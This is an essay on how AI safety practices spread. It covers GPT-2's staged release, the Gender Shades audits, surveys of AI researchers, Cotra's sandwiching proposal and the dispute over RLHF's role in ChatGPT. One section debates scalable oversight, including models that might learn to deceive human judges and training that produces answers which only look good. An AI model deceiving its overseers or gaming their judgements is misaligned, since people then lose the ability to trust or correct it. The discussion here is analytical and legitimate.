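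A developer that fears misuse and one that wants to charge for access will both keep the weights private, but they have reason to act differently otherwise. With GPT-2, OpenAI explained what it feared, gave outsiders access to the model, published the outsiders' findings, and eventually released the full model's weights. A company protecting a valuable product has no reason to release the weights. Selling access online has a safety benefit, because the developer can cut off abusive users, but the revenue is enough to explain why companies do it.

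AI research did become more closed, as Zhang had feared, though probably not because of GPT-2. OpenAI's example may have made secrecy easier to defend, since later companies could cite safety as a reason for secrecy they wanted anyway. Nobody can tell how much difference this made, because the commercial incentive for secrecy was growing at the same time.

Companies that publish weights have mostly moved away from restraint. In 2026, Google released its Gemma 4 models under a standard open licence, without the use restrictions placed on earlier versions. The practice of studying a model's dangers before release has lasted best, and OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. But by then, developers had other reasons to do so because of dangerous-capability evaluations and frontier safety policies.

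Clark returned to the decision in 2024, when anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. The students' version had cost 2,500 times as much. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark compares predicting AI's dangers to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. The model OpenAI chose was impressive enough to attract attention but not dangerous enough to show that the delay had been necessary. Staged release completed three of the four steps by which an example becomes a norm. It was noticed, believed and copied, at least among some developers, but it did not last.

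### The face analysis audits

In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) classified faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained as few as 5% darker-skinned people, so a product could do well on them while failing on much of the population. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of photographs of members of parliament, 46% of them darker-skinned and 45% women.

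They gave the photographs to each product and calculated the error rate for each group *S*:

*err*(*S*) = misclassified faces in *S* / faces in *S* that the software classified

In December 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent their Gender Shades results to the three companies they had audited, in a version of the paper that didn't name the companies. This gave the companies time to respond before publication. The published version named them, and the *New York Times* linked to it when it reported the findings on 9 February 2018. Computer security researchers use a similar procedure when they find a flaw in a product.

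Six months later, Raji and Buolamwini set out to measure the effect of this publicity (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They repeated the test on new versions of the companies' products and on products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Total error, May 2017 | Total error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
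|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

In 2018, all five products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women and their lowest on lighter-skinned men. They made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, so the gap between the two groups is nearly the same as the error rate for darker-skinned women. That rate fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies.

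### How much the comparison proves

Most accounts of how a safety practice spread can only compare the field before and after, so they cannot separate the example's effect from general progress. Here the companies outside the first audit serve as a rough comparison group. With full data, one would calculate

*effect* = (*N*₂₀₁₈ − *N*₂₀₁₇) − (*U*₂₀₁₈ − *U*₂₀₁₇)

where *N* is the average gap at the named companies and *U* is the average gap at the unnamed ones. The named companies' average fell from 29.6 points to 7.3. The unnamed companies' average in 2018 was 26.9, close to where the others had started.

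*U*₂₀₁₇ is unknown because nobody ran the test on Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017. If their software had improved by 22 points, the average for the named companies, it would have started with an error rate of about 49% for darker-skinned women. That is about the error rate of random guessing, since the software chose between only two answers. General progress in face analysis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

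IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is further evidence that the audit mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared the test photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained their software on them, although the published paper contained enough information for someone to reassemble the set.

The comparison still cannot rule out differences between the companies that were unrelated to being named. Buolamwini and Gebru chose prominent products rather than a random sample, and the makers might have been about to improve them anyway. Amazon's result makes this less likely, since it had resources comparable to IBM's and Microsoft's and did worst of all, but one company is a small sample. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private warning, so it may have started work before the warning. Microsoft and Megvii took a little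 over six months.

The companies the audit didn't name had also heard about it, and the head of one, Kairos, published a response. If the publicity led them to improve at all, comparing them with the named companies understates the audit's total effect. Buolamwini was evaluating the influence of her own work, although she and Raji published figures that others could dispute. Few audits of AI systems lead companies to change their products, so the success of *Gender Shades* is unusual.

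The improvement was also narrower than it appears from the numbers. In 2019, the US standards agency tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM, which blamed poor data for its errors, assembled a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without their owners' consent. It also reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

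### Why the companies responded

Buolamwini and Gebru had several advantages that OpenAI lacked. They named three competing companies, so each had to worry that the other two would improve first. They summed up the problem in a number that a journalist could print and a customer could understand. The number was embarrassing because it showed that a product on sale failed one group of people far more often than another. In its warning about GPT-2, OpenAI accused nobody and described a harm that had not happened yet.

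The fix was also easier than giving up a product. Microsoft and IBM said they had improved their training data, and total error fell along with the gap, so the companies had better software to sell. Researchers who followed OpenAI's example had to give up recognition and the chance for others to build on their work, with no benefit to themselves.

A company that improves its software helps its customers whatever its competitors do, but holding back a language model achieves little once somebody else releases a similar one. A promise to stop training dangerous models likewise achieves little if other companies keep training them. Showing that one company can keep such a promise therefore does less to persuade the others than an audit of their products would.

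In June 2020 the face analysis companies went further and gave up sales. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon stopped selling its software to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, but the companies acted only after protests for racial equality had spread across the United States.

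## What changed among academic researchers

Raji and Buolamwini could measure the effect of *Gender Shades* by retesting the companies' products. *Concrete Problems* was meant to win over academics. Its effect on them can't be measured as directly, but their papers, citations and survey answers each give a partial view of whether safety became a normal subject for them.

### Papers and co-authors

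Roytburg and Miller (2025) made the largest count of papers, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They wanted to know how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. AI safety researchers mostly study how to control powerful systems, and *Concrete Problems* set much of their technical agenda. AI ethics researchers mostly study injustice in systems already in use, as *Gender Shades* did.

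Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model throw out the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers, about 6% of the total. They gave each paper a score:

*s* = safety terms matched / (safety terms matched + ethics terms matched)

The 2,874 papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety papers, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics papers, and the 609 with scores in between as mixed. A paper with nine safety terms and one ethics term was therefore mixed.

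| Year | Safety and ethics papers | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | |
| 2021 | 667 | +31% |
| 2022 | 938 | +41% |
| 2023 | 1,181 | +26% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | +58% |
| 2025 | 1,275 | incomplete |

The yearly total more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. The 2025 figure leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest conferences, because they had not yet published their official proceedings. Some of the growth occurred because machine learning conferences were accepting more papers on every subject, not only safety and ethics. Two of the language conferences also skip some years, and both met in 2024 but only one in 2023.

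Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*) found 1,780 papers on safety alone up to July 2025. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from a list of safety organisations and individual researchers. Their method would miss a jailbreak paper by a professor with no ties to those groups, which Roytburg and Miller would probably catch. But Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, though many safety researchers publish that way, and both teams left out blog posts. Neither count is a good measure of how much safety research exists, but Roytburg and Miller's conference count is the better guide to how far the subject has spread among academics.

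Of the 9,634 people who wrote only safety papers, 8,401 had just one paper in the collection. An agenda paper might well lead many people to try the subject once, but so might a fashion for it. Some of these authors were also newcomers who had not had time to write a second paper.

Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with a single paper before they studied who works with whom, which left 4,564 people. They then measured homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same group. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but the arithmetic works. For every 100 links between the two groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

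(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This sum has no category for authors who had written on both subjects, although they were 51% of the people in the network. The calculation must have left them out or assigned each to one side, and either choice could make the division look sharper than it is. Some of the result also comes from the method itself, because authors are labelled by the papers they wrote. Two people who wrote a safety paper together are therefore already likely to have the same label.

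The study's other well-known finding is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller's abstract says that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups, but their results give a figure of this kind for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, and 77.0% when they kept the labels and rewired the links at random. A few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, whatever the field.

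There is better evidence of a gap in how many safety and ethics researchers can reach each other at all. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The two groups were therefore noticeably but far from completely separated.

The study suggests that safety researchers had limited success in persuading ethics researchers, the researchers closest to their own field. Ethics researchers often object that attention to human extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Presenting worries about extinction as well-defined engineering problems helps persuade sceptical engineers, but it doesn't answer that objection. The findings don't show whether demonstration research persuaded machine learning researchers as a whole, because someone who gave up image recognition for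 safety in 2022 would appear in the study only as a safety researcher with safety co-authors.

### What a citation is worth

Citations seem a more direct measure because they identify the work a researcher had in mind, but a total gives equal weight to citations made for very different reasons. By 2024, the paper that introduced Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons had more than 1,000 citations, according to Chehbouni and colleagues.

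Many citations only provide background. Roytburg and Miller did not use Anthropic's dataset, but they cite it for the statement that transparency research tries to make automated decisions understandable to the people affected. The dataset has a different purpose, but the citation still counts toward its total.

Other researchers use Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers as data. For a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had Anthropic's model Claude extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned the top nine into statements for people to agree or disagree with. The survey could not have taken the same form without Gates's work, but someone who thought Gates was wrong about the danger could have used the transcripts in the same way.

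The third possibility is that researchers take up a project's aim. A likely example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its organisers gathered research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of priorities. They sent a draft to everyone attending their conference and to a steering committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, then revised it over several rounds of comments. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers took part, as did people from governments and civil society. Olah had sought support for *Concrete Problems* in a similar way, on a much smaller scale.

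It is unclear whether the Singapore list descends from the 2016 one. Russell had put his name to a list of research priorities in 2015, before *Concrete Problems* appeared. An aim can also spread from person to person without anyone citing the work that started it, so citation counts can miss the influence that demonstration research is meant to have, while including many citations that don't matter.

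### What researchers tell pollsters

In the five surveys described here, AI researchers said whether safety should have a higher priority than it had at the time. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in autumn 2019, chosen in the same way as those in the 2016 survey.

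| Year | Survey | Respondents | Wanted safety to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 49% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 68% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | about 70% |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 72% |

The news site DailyAI reported the 2023 figure, and Alexander reported the 2024 one. Sampling error alone could explain the difference between those two years, but not the rise since 2016. AI Impacts also noted in 2023 that the share who wanted "much more" priority for safety was far higher than in 2016.

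The percentages in one sense understate the change, because the field grew between 2016 and 2024. There was little safety research in 2016, so someone who answered "more" could have wanted quite a modest amount. Someone who gave the same answer in 2024 wanted more than a much larger field was already producing.

The definition of safety also changed when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the 2016 version after consulting safety researchers. They described safety as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which few engineers would object to, and warned that the new definition might account for some of the increase. AI Impacts reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that it kept nearly all its questions the same from 2016 to 2023, so the rise over the whole period is probably real. It is less certain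 that most of the rise had happened by 2019. AI Impacts also recruited from six conferences in 2023, up from two, which brought in different kinds of researchers.

People who worry about AI may be keener to answer surveys about it. Paul Christiano worked through an example in a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be only about 20%. In general, if *o* is the share observed in the survey and people who hold the view are *r* times as likely to answer, the true share is

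*p* = *o* / [*o* + *r*(1 − *o*)]

With *r* = 3, the 72% who wanted more priority for safety in 2024 would shrink to 46%, which is not a majority, and the 49% from 2016 would shrink to 24%. Bias of this kind makes the level of support doubtful but would barely change the rise, unless the bias grew between the surveys. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 17% of the people contacted replied. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics and had fewer citations.

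Their survey also happened to take place during OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. They found that 59% of researchers agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of their work before publishing it. While 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought that they must always share a trained model. OpenAI therefore didn't break a rule that most researchers held when it withheld the full GPT-2. Nobody had asked the same questions before GPT-2, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI's example changed anyone's mind. Support for review before publication was higher among people who knew more about AI safety.

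The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to Alexander, over half of the respondents in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something like it. But the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". The UCL team had asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" The two results are compatible, because a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance when asked for a number, yet think first of disinformation or lost jobs when asked what is worrying. Safety advocates can fairly say that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that it is their main worry.

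Field's survey helps explain the agreement. It is small, with 111 respondents out of 1,090 people contacted, and about a tenth of them were safety researchers, many from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

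Many also knew little about the subject. Among the academics, 30% had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, the figure was 63%. For instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, it was 70%. (Field's abstract reports that only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results do not bear this out. They show that 37% knew at least a little about it.)

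Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary specialisation. About 44% of the same academics knew equally little about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses. But *Concrete Problems* listed scalable oversight as one of its five problems, and nearly a decade later most of the academics in Field's sample did not know what the term meant.

Field also found that the people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried, and concluded that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the correlation does not establish it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

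### How much was due to ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could judge AI's progress by trying it themselves. ChatGPT and the stronger models that followed may explain most of the change in academic attitudes.

Researchers' answers to some questions changed a lot between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, which ran fourteen months apart, with ChatGPT's release in between. In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060; in 2023, they moved that date to 2047. Their forecast for the full automation of work moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

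By contrast, if Zhang and colleagues' figure is even roughly comparable with the others, support for giving safety more priority rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2019, then by only four in the five years that included ChatGPT's release. The number of safety and ethics papers did not jump suddenly either. It grew by 84% from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them, and by 99% from 2022 to 2024.

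The change had started before ChatGPT, so demonstration research is a possible cause, but there are others. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and newspapers ran many stories about biased algorithms. In 2019, researchers rated bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical systems, privacy and surveillance as their highest concerns, which fit these events better than they fit the safety agenda. Researchers gave "value alignment", the problem of making AI systems share human values, significantly less importance than the American public did.

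Field's results also suggest that *Concrete Problems* and its successors did not directly persuade most academics, since more of them would then know the terms. It seems more likely that a minority read the papers and took up the work, while the majority came to favour safety in general because AI was visibly getting better and sometimes going wrong. The minority may still have had a large influence, since it includes the people who teach the courses, review the papers and supervise the students.

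To separate the effect of an argument from that of the news, researchers would have to question the same people shortly before and after they heard the argument. The organisers of a public event at Harvard did this with their audience, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes. Little else can change people's minds in one evening, but the method cannot show whether the change lasts, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical. One question used the wording of a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70% of American voters had agreed with that wording, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates. This gap of about 30 points is bigger than the whole rise among AI researchers since 2016, so it matters a lot that successive surveys reach the same sort of people.

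The most recent survey's results are harder to attribute to agreeable wording. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A slowdown would affect the researchers' own field, whereas more safety research could be left to others. The most likely reason for their view is that models had become much more capable by then, though staged experiments and published tests of those models may have contributed.

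### How academics describe the change

Academics' own accounts supply some of what the numbers leave out. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects several of them. (The magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so its decision to publish criticism of the field deserves some credit.)

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of somebody "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". But she also called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers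 with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. Almost all of that period came after ChatGPT's release, so the rise in applications may have a different cause from the earlier shift in opinion.

AI safety has gained respect among academics faster than the people associated with it have. Krueger had warned on LessWrong, the web forum where many safety researchers post their work, that some claims made there led established academics to think its users were overconfident and ignorant. Specialists in language processing complained about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They said the newcomers ignored the main conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods.

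Academics did follow the safety community's lead on interpretability, and not only because the results impressed them. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers close to them. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more cheerful account of why their colleagues had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, while American government agencies showed little interest in funding alignment. Academics who switch to safety for the money may still do excellent work, but their switch is due at least as much to grant-makers as to persuasive papers.

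Many safety researchers had stopped trying to reach academics. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear so often. In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit to machine learning conferences. Some said they were too busy, some that they did not know how to write that kind of paper, and others that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

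## What the strategy cost

The safety researchers who told Krueger they were too busy for machine learning conferences chose their own work over influence. Demonstration research involves the same choice on a larger scale, because talented people who are making a method attractive to other laboratories can't use that time for other research. Making AI systems better behaved can also make them more useful, which attracts investment and may lead to dangerous systems sooner.

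Someone could believe in only one of these drawbacks. They might, for example, think that RLHF made no difference to AI's commercial success but still regret that several able researchers spent years on it.

### Cotra's case for working on existing models

In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking only for herself, argued that more safety researchers should work on the strongest models available. She used health advice as an example. GPT-3's training data included so much text about symptoms and remedies that the model could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit could. But OpenAI had trained it to continue a text as some internet user might, so anyone who asked it for advice was likely to get an imitation of those strangers. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how to get a model's best advice when it contains more information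 about the subject than its trainers have, and how to tell whether they had succeeded.

She suggested practising on tasks that a model does better than some people but worse than others, an approach she called sandwiching. Suppose a model can write better programs than someone who has never programmed, but worse ones than a professional. Researchers first train it with feedback from professionals to see how well it can do. They then try to get the same performance using only feedback from people who can't program. These people can split the task into small parts or use AI assistants that explain technical terms, but they can't draw on the professionals' knowledge. A method that worked across several subjects and skill levels might still work when no person was more capable than the model.

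Cotra expected this research to build practical skills and tools, to provide better AI assistants for later safety work, and perhaps to uncover or test a lasting solution. She also hoped it would change the field. Funders and reviewers could judge the results more easily than philosophical arguments. One experienced researcher could direct many others, and a good software engineer could retrain in six to twelve months. She thought such work could eventually make up a constant share of all machine learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%.

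Cotra expected impressive results to win over other machine learning researchers and to raise the standing of people who worried about catastrophe. She would not have supported the work for that reason alone, but she thought it could be the deciding factor.

Cotra expected readers to suspect that she was recommending what a profit-seeking company would do anyway. To improve a product, such a company would often just build a larger model, and it would choose easy tasks and hire the best experts to judge the answers. The researchers Cotra had in mind would keep the model the same size, pick a difficult task and deliberately do without the best judges. She called OpenAI's work on summaries the closest existing example of this approach, but noted that the models had not really gone beyond what the hired judges could evaluate.

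### Her critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was friendlier than Cotra had expected. He said that if he saw another proposal as good as the summarising project and Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it, he would write to other funders or perhaps have his institute pay for it.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Cotra's approach would use feedback to improve the model's answers without showing researchers where its medical knowledge was or why it used that knowledge only some of the time. He thought everyone would die if people still understood AI systems this poorly when the systems surpassed them, and he preferred research that looked inside the model. Cotra replied that there was room for both, and reworded her proposal to emphasize human feedback less. She kept sandwiching as an example because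 it was concrete and researchers could easily tell whether they had made progress.

Yudkowsky also warned against trusting a method because it had worked on weaker systems. A way of helping untrained people judge a model's answers might work only until the model can predict human psychology in detail. In answer to a similar worry, Cotra said she thought small acts of deception would probably come before catastrophic ones, and that people who worked with real models would be best placed to notice and study them. This is plausible, but it depends on the early deceptions being clumsy enough to notice.

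Hubinger feared that most of the effort would go into engineering unrelated to alignment, such as the great deal of medicine-specific work needed to get GPT-3 to give good medical advice. He preferred that researchers try directly to get a model to tell people everything it knows. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a check that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the work of turning a model into a product. She also worried that researchers who simply aimed for honesty would spend their time correcting mistakes anyone could spot. Hubinger said her reply made him more convinced, but he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

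After Cotra published her argument, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised an objection that applies to demonstration research in general. If people judge a project by whether the model's answers look good, the researchers may end up with answers that only look good. Producing something impressive is much easier than solving the hard problem, so the most impressive results will probably come from people who have avoided that problem. Wentworth therefore wanted to keep experts out of the training entirely. Cotra agreed about the experts, and replied that a successful sandwiching experiment would impress machine learning researchers more than ordinary human feedback. She added that so little work had gone into the problem that nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard.

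Wentworth thought people did know, because businesses have faced similar problems for centuries. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer would. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the law for a year might do as well as the expert. That would take a person too long, but many copies of an AI system could divide up the studying. Cotra gave the example of choosing a house by sending a copy of yourself to every neighbourhood in every city, with each copy reporting on one feature. Wentworth pointed out that this assumes a problem can be broken into small parts for separate workers to solve. House-hunting probably can be, but drafting a contract may be harder to divide, since one clause can change the meaning of another.

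The early history of RLHF gives Wentworth's warning some support. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's success mainly by whether its contractors preferred the answers, and other companies copied the method because customers liked the results. Neither the contractors' preferences nor the customers' approval shows whether the method would work on questions the contractors couldn't judge.

### What the same people might have done

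In a later discussion about RLHF, one reader argued that safety researchers should have left the method to large companies, which were bound to train their models on human feedback because they needed products that did what customers wanted. The researchers could then have studied how human feedback would eventually fail. Another reader agreed with this as a general rule, but pointed out that ten years earlier people had feared they would have to write human values into a formula by hand. Safety researchers, this reader suggested, might be part of the reason everyone now took it for granted that companies would use human feedback.

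Paul Christiano's defence is that researchers could not have studied the later failures properly without first building the basic version. His more ambitious ideas, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, rely on the same techniques. In his view, much earlier alignment research had been wasted on difficulties that would matter only if human feedback proved impossibly expensive.

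Christiano acknowledged that most of the follow-up work he had hoped for did not go well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred. The researchers could have let somebody else develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that work with small models. He called this the most compelling argument that the early work had achieved little.

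The strategy cost little more than doing the same project without an audience in mind. In the 2017 experiment, using people as judges instead of a computer program added about $36 of labour to a typical Atari run. But if some of the field's best researchers would otherwise have worked on a different project, the strategy could have taken up several years of their time.

Nobody can observe what the OpenAI group would have produced if they had worked on theory instead. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Cotra reported that he considered theory a better use of his own time, though he ranked work like hers among the best that many people could do. His choice is weak evidence about whether he should have started working on RLHF, because he is one researcher and he made it after RLHF worked. Comparing the OpenAI group with people who stayed in theory would not settle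 the question either, because the two groups had different skills and nobody agrees on how to measure progress in theory.

The researchers' own judgement at the time is useful evidence, but they are often unsure. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a departing employee of the grant-maker writes that working at Anthropic might be the best way to help with advanced AI, but adds, "I'm not confident Anthropic is the best place for this". Grant-makers could get somewhat better evidence by recording their second choice each time they fund a project, then checking years later what became of the second choices that got funding elsewhere.

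### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

Christiano published his defence in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder methods. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it.

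Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which few members of the public had used, and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

By Cotra's own reasoning, this would be a serious drawback. In 2021 she estimated that the world spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on the kind of alignment work she wanted. Each dollar of that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as safety. She thought this unlikely, though she admitted that exciting demonstrations were more likely to attract investors than written arguments. An effect of $10 billion would exceed this ratio unless the safety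 work behind it had cost at least $100 million, and she estimated spending on all other alignment research at only tens of millions of dollars a year.

Christiano denied that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success. In comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating good answers. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, that anyone could use it easily, and that the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed this progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

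The comparison between the two models is weaker than it looks. OpenAI said it used the best data available when it trained each model, so the newer one may have had better data as well as RLHF. An average over ordinary tasks may also miss what a company cares about most. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that two models can have similar average scores while one is far easier to provoke into producing output that embarrasses its maker. Habryka thought such outputs were the main obstacle that earlier chatbots had failed to overcome, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over them.

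They also disagreed about whether RLHF would have come into use anyway. Habryka noted that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other company focused on making AI more capable that set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind's Sparrow also used RLHF, but its senior researcher had brought the method from OpenAI. The known cases before ChatGPT mostly trace back to one small group of people.

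Christiano gave John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as an example of someone who would have done it anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and Schulman had co-written both agenda papers, from 2016 and 2021. A team with no connection to Christiano's circle would be better evidence.

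Habryka also complained that the argument had changed. In earlier conversations, people working on RLHF had told him the work was valuable because it might not happen otherwise. Now that it seemed to have helped start a commercial race, they were saying it was inevitable. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop it eventually, and that the point was to do it sooner.

Cotra wrote in 2021 that, without Christiano, nobody would have published a human feedback paper of similar scale and quality for perhaps another year. Her guess is particularly useful because she made it before ChatGPT, when a large effect counted in the work's favour.

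### From dollars to weeks

To turn $10 billion into time, one needs to know how much the world was spending. Habryka guessed between $200 billion and $500 billion for 2023, counting start-ups and the research budgets of companies such as Google and Microsoft:

$10 billion / $500 billion = 2%

$10 billion / $200 billion = 5%

Christiano had called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable because he was imagining a much smaller total. Once he understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that it would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate is plausible. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2% to 5% more for a year would add 7 to 18 days of progress, and in practice each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

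Another reader thought Habryka's total was too high. If four large companies had each spent $50 billion, each could have paid for about 55,000 people, a quarter to a half of its staff. The reader suggested about $50 billion for the large companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups would make the total $150 billion and raise ChatGPT's share to about 7%.

Christiano had also worried that if people gave every important event this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He later withdrew part of this objection, because variances add up but effects don't. If 100 independent events each raised or lowered investment by $10 billion, the typical variation in the total would be

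√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and not $1,000 billion, since many of the effects would cancel out. Investment could easily vary that much, so there was room for ChatGPT to have had an effect of $10 billion.

Habryka guessed that each dollar of the extra investment ChatGPT attracted would speed up dangerous AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. Much ordinary AI investment goes into applications, but he expected a good part of this money to go directly into building more general systems. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

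| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | his own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | a few days |
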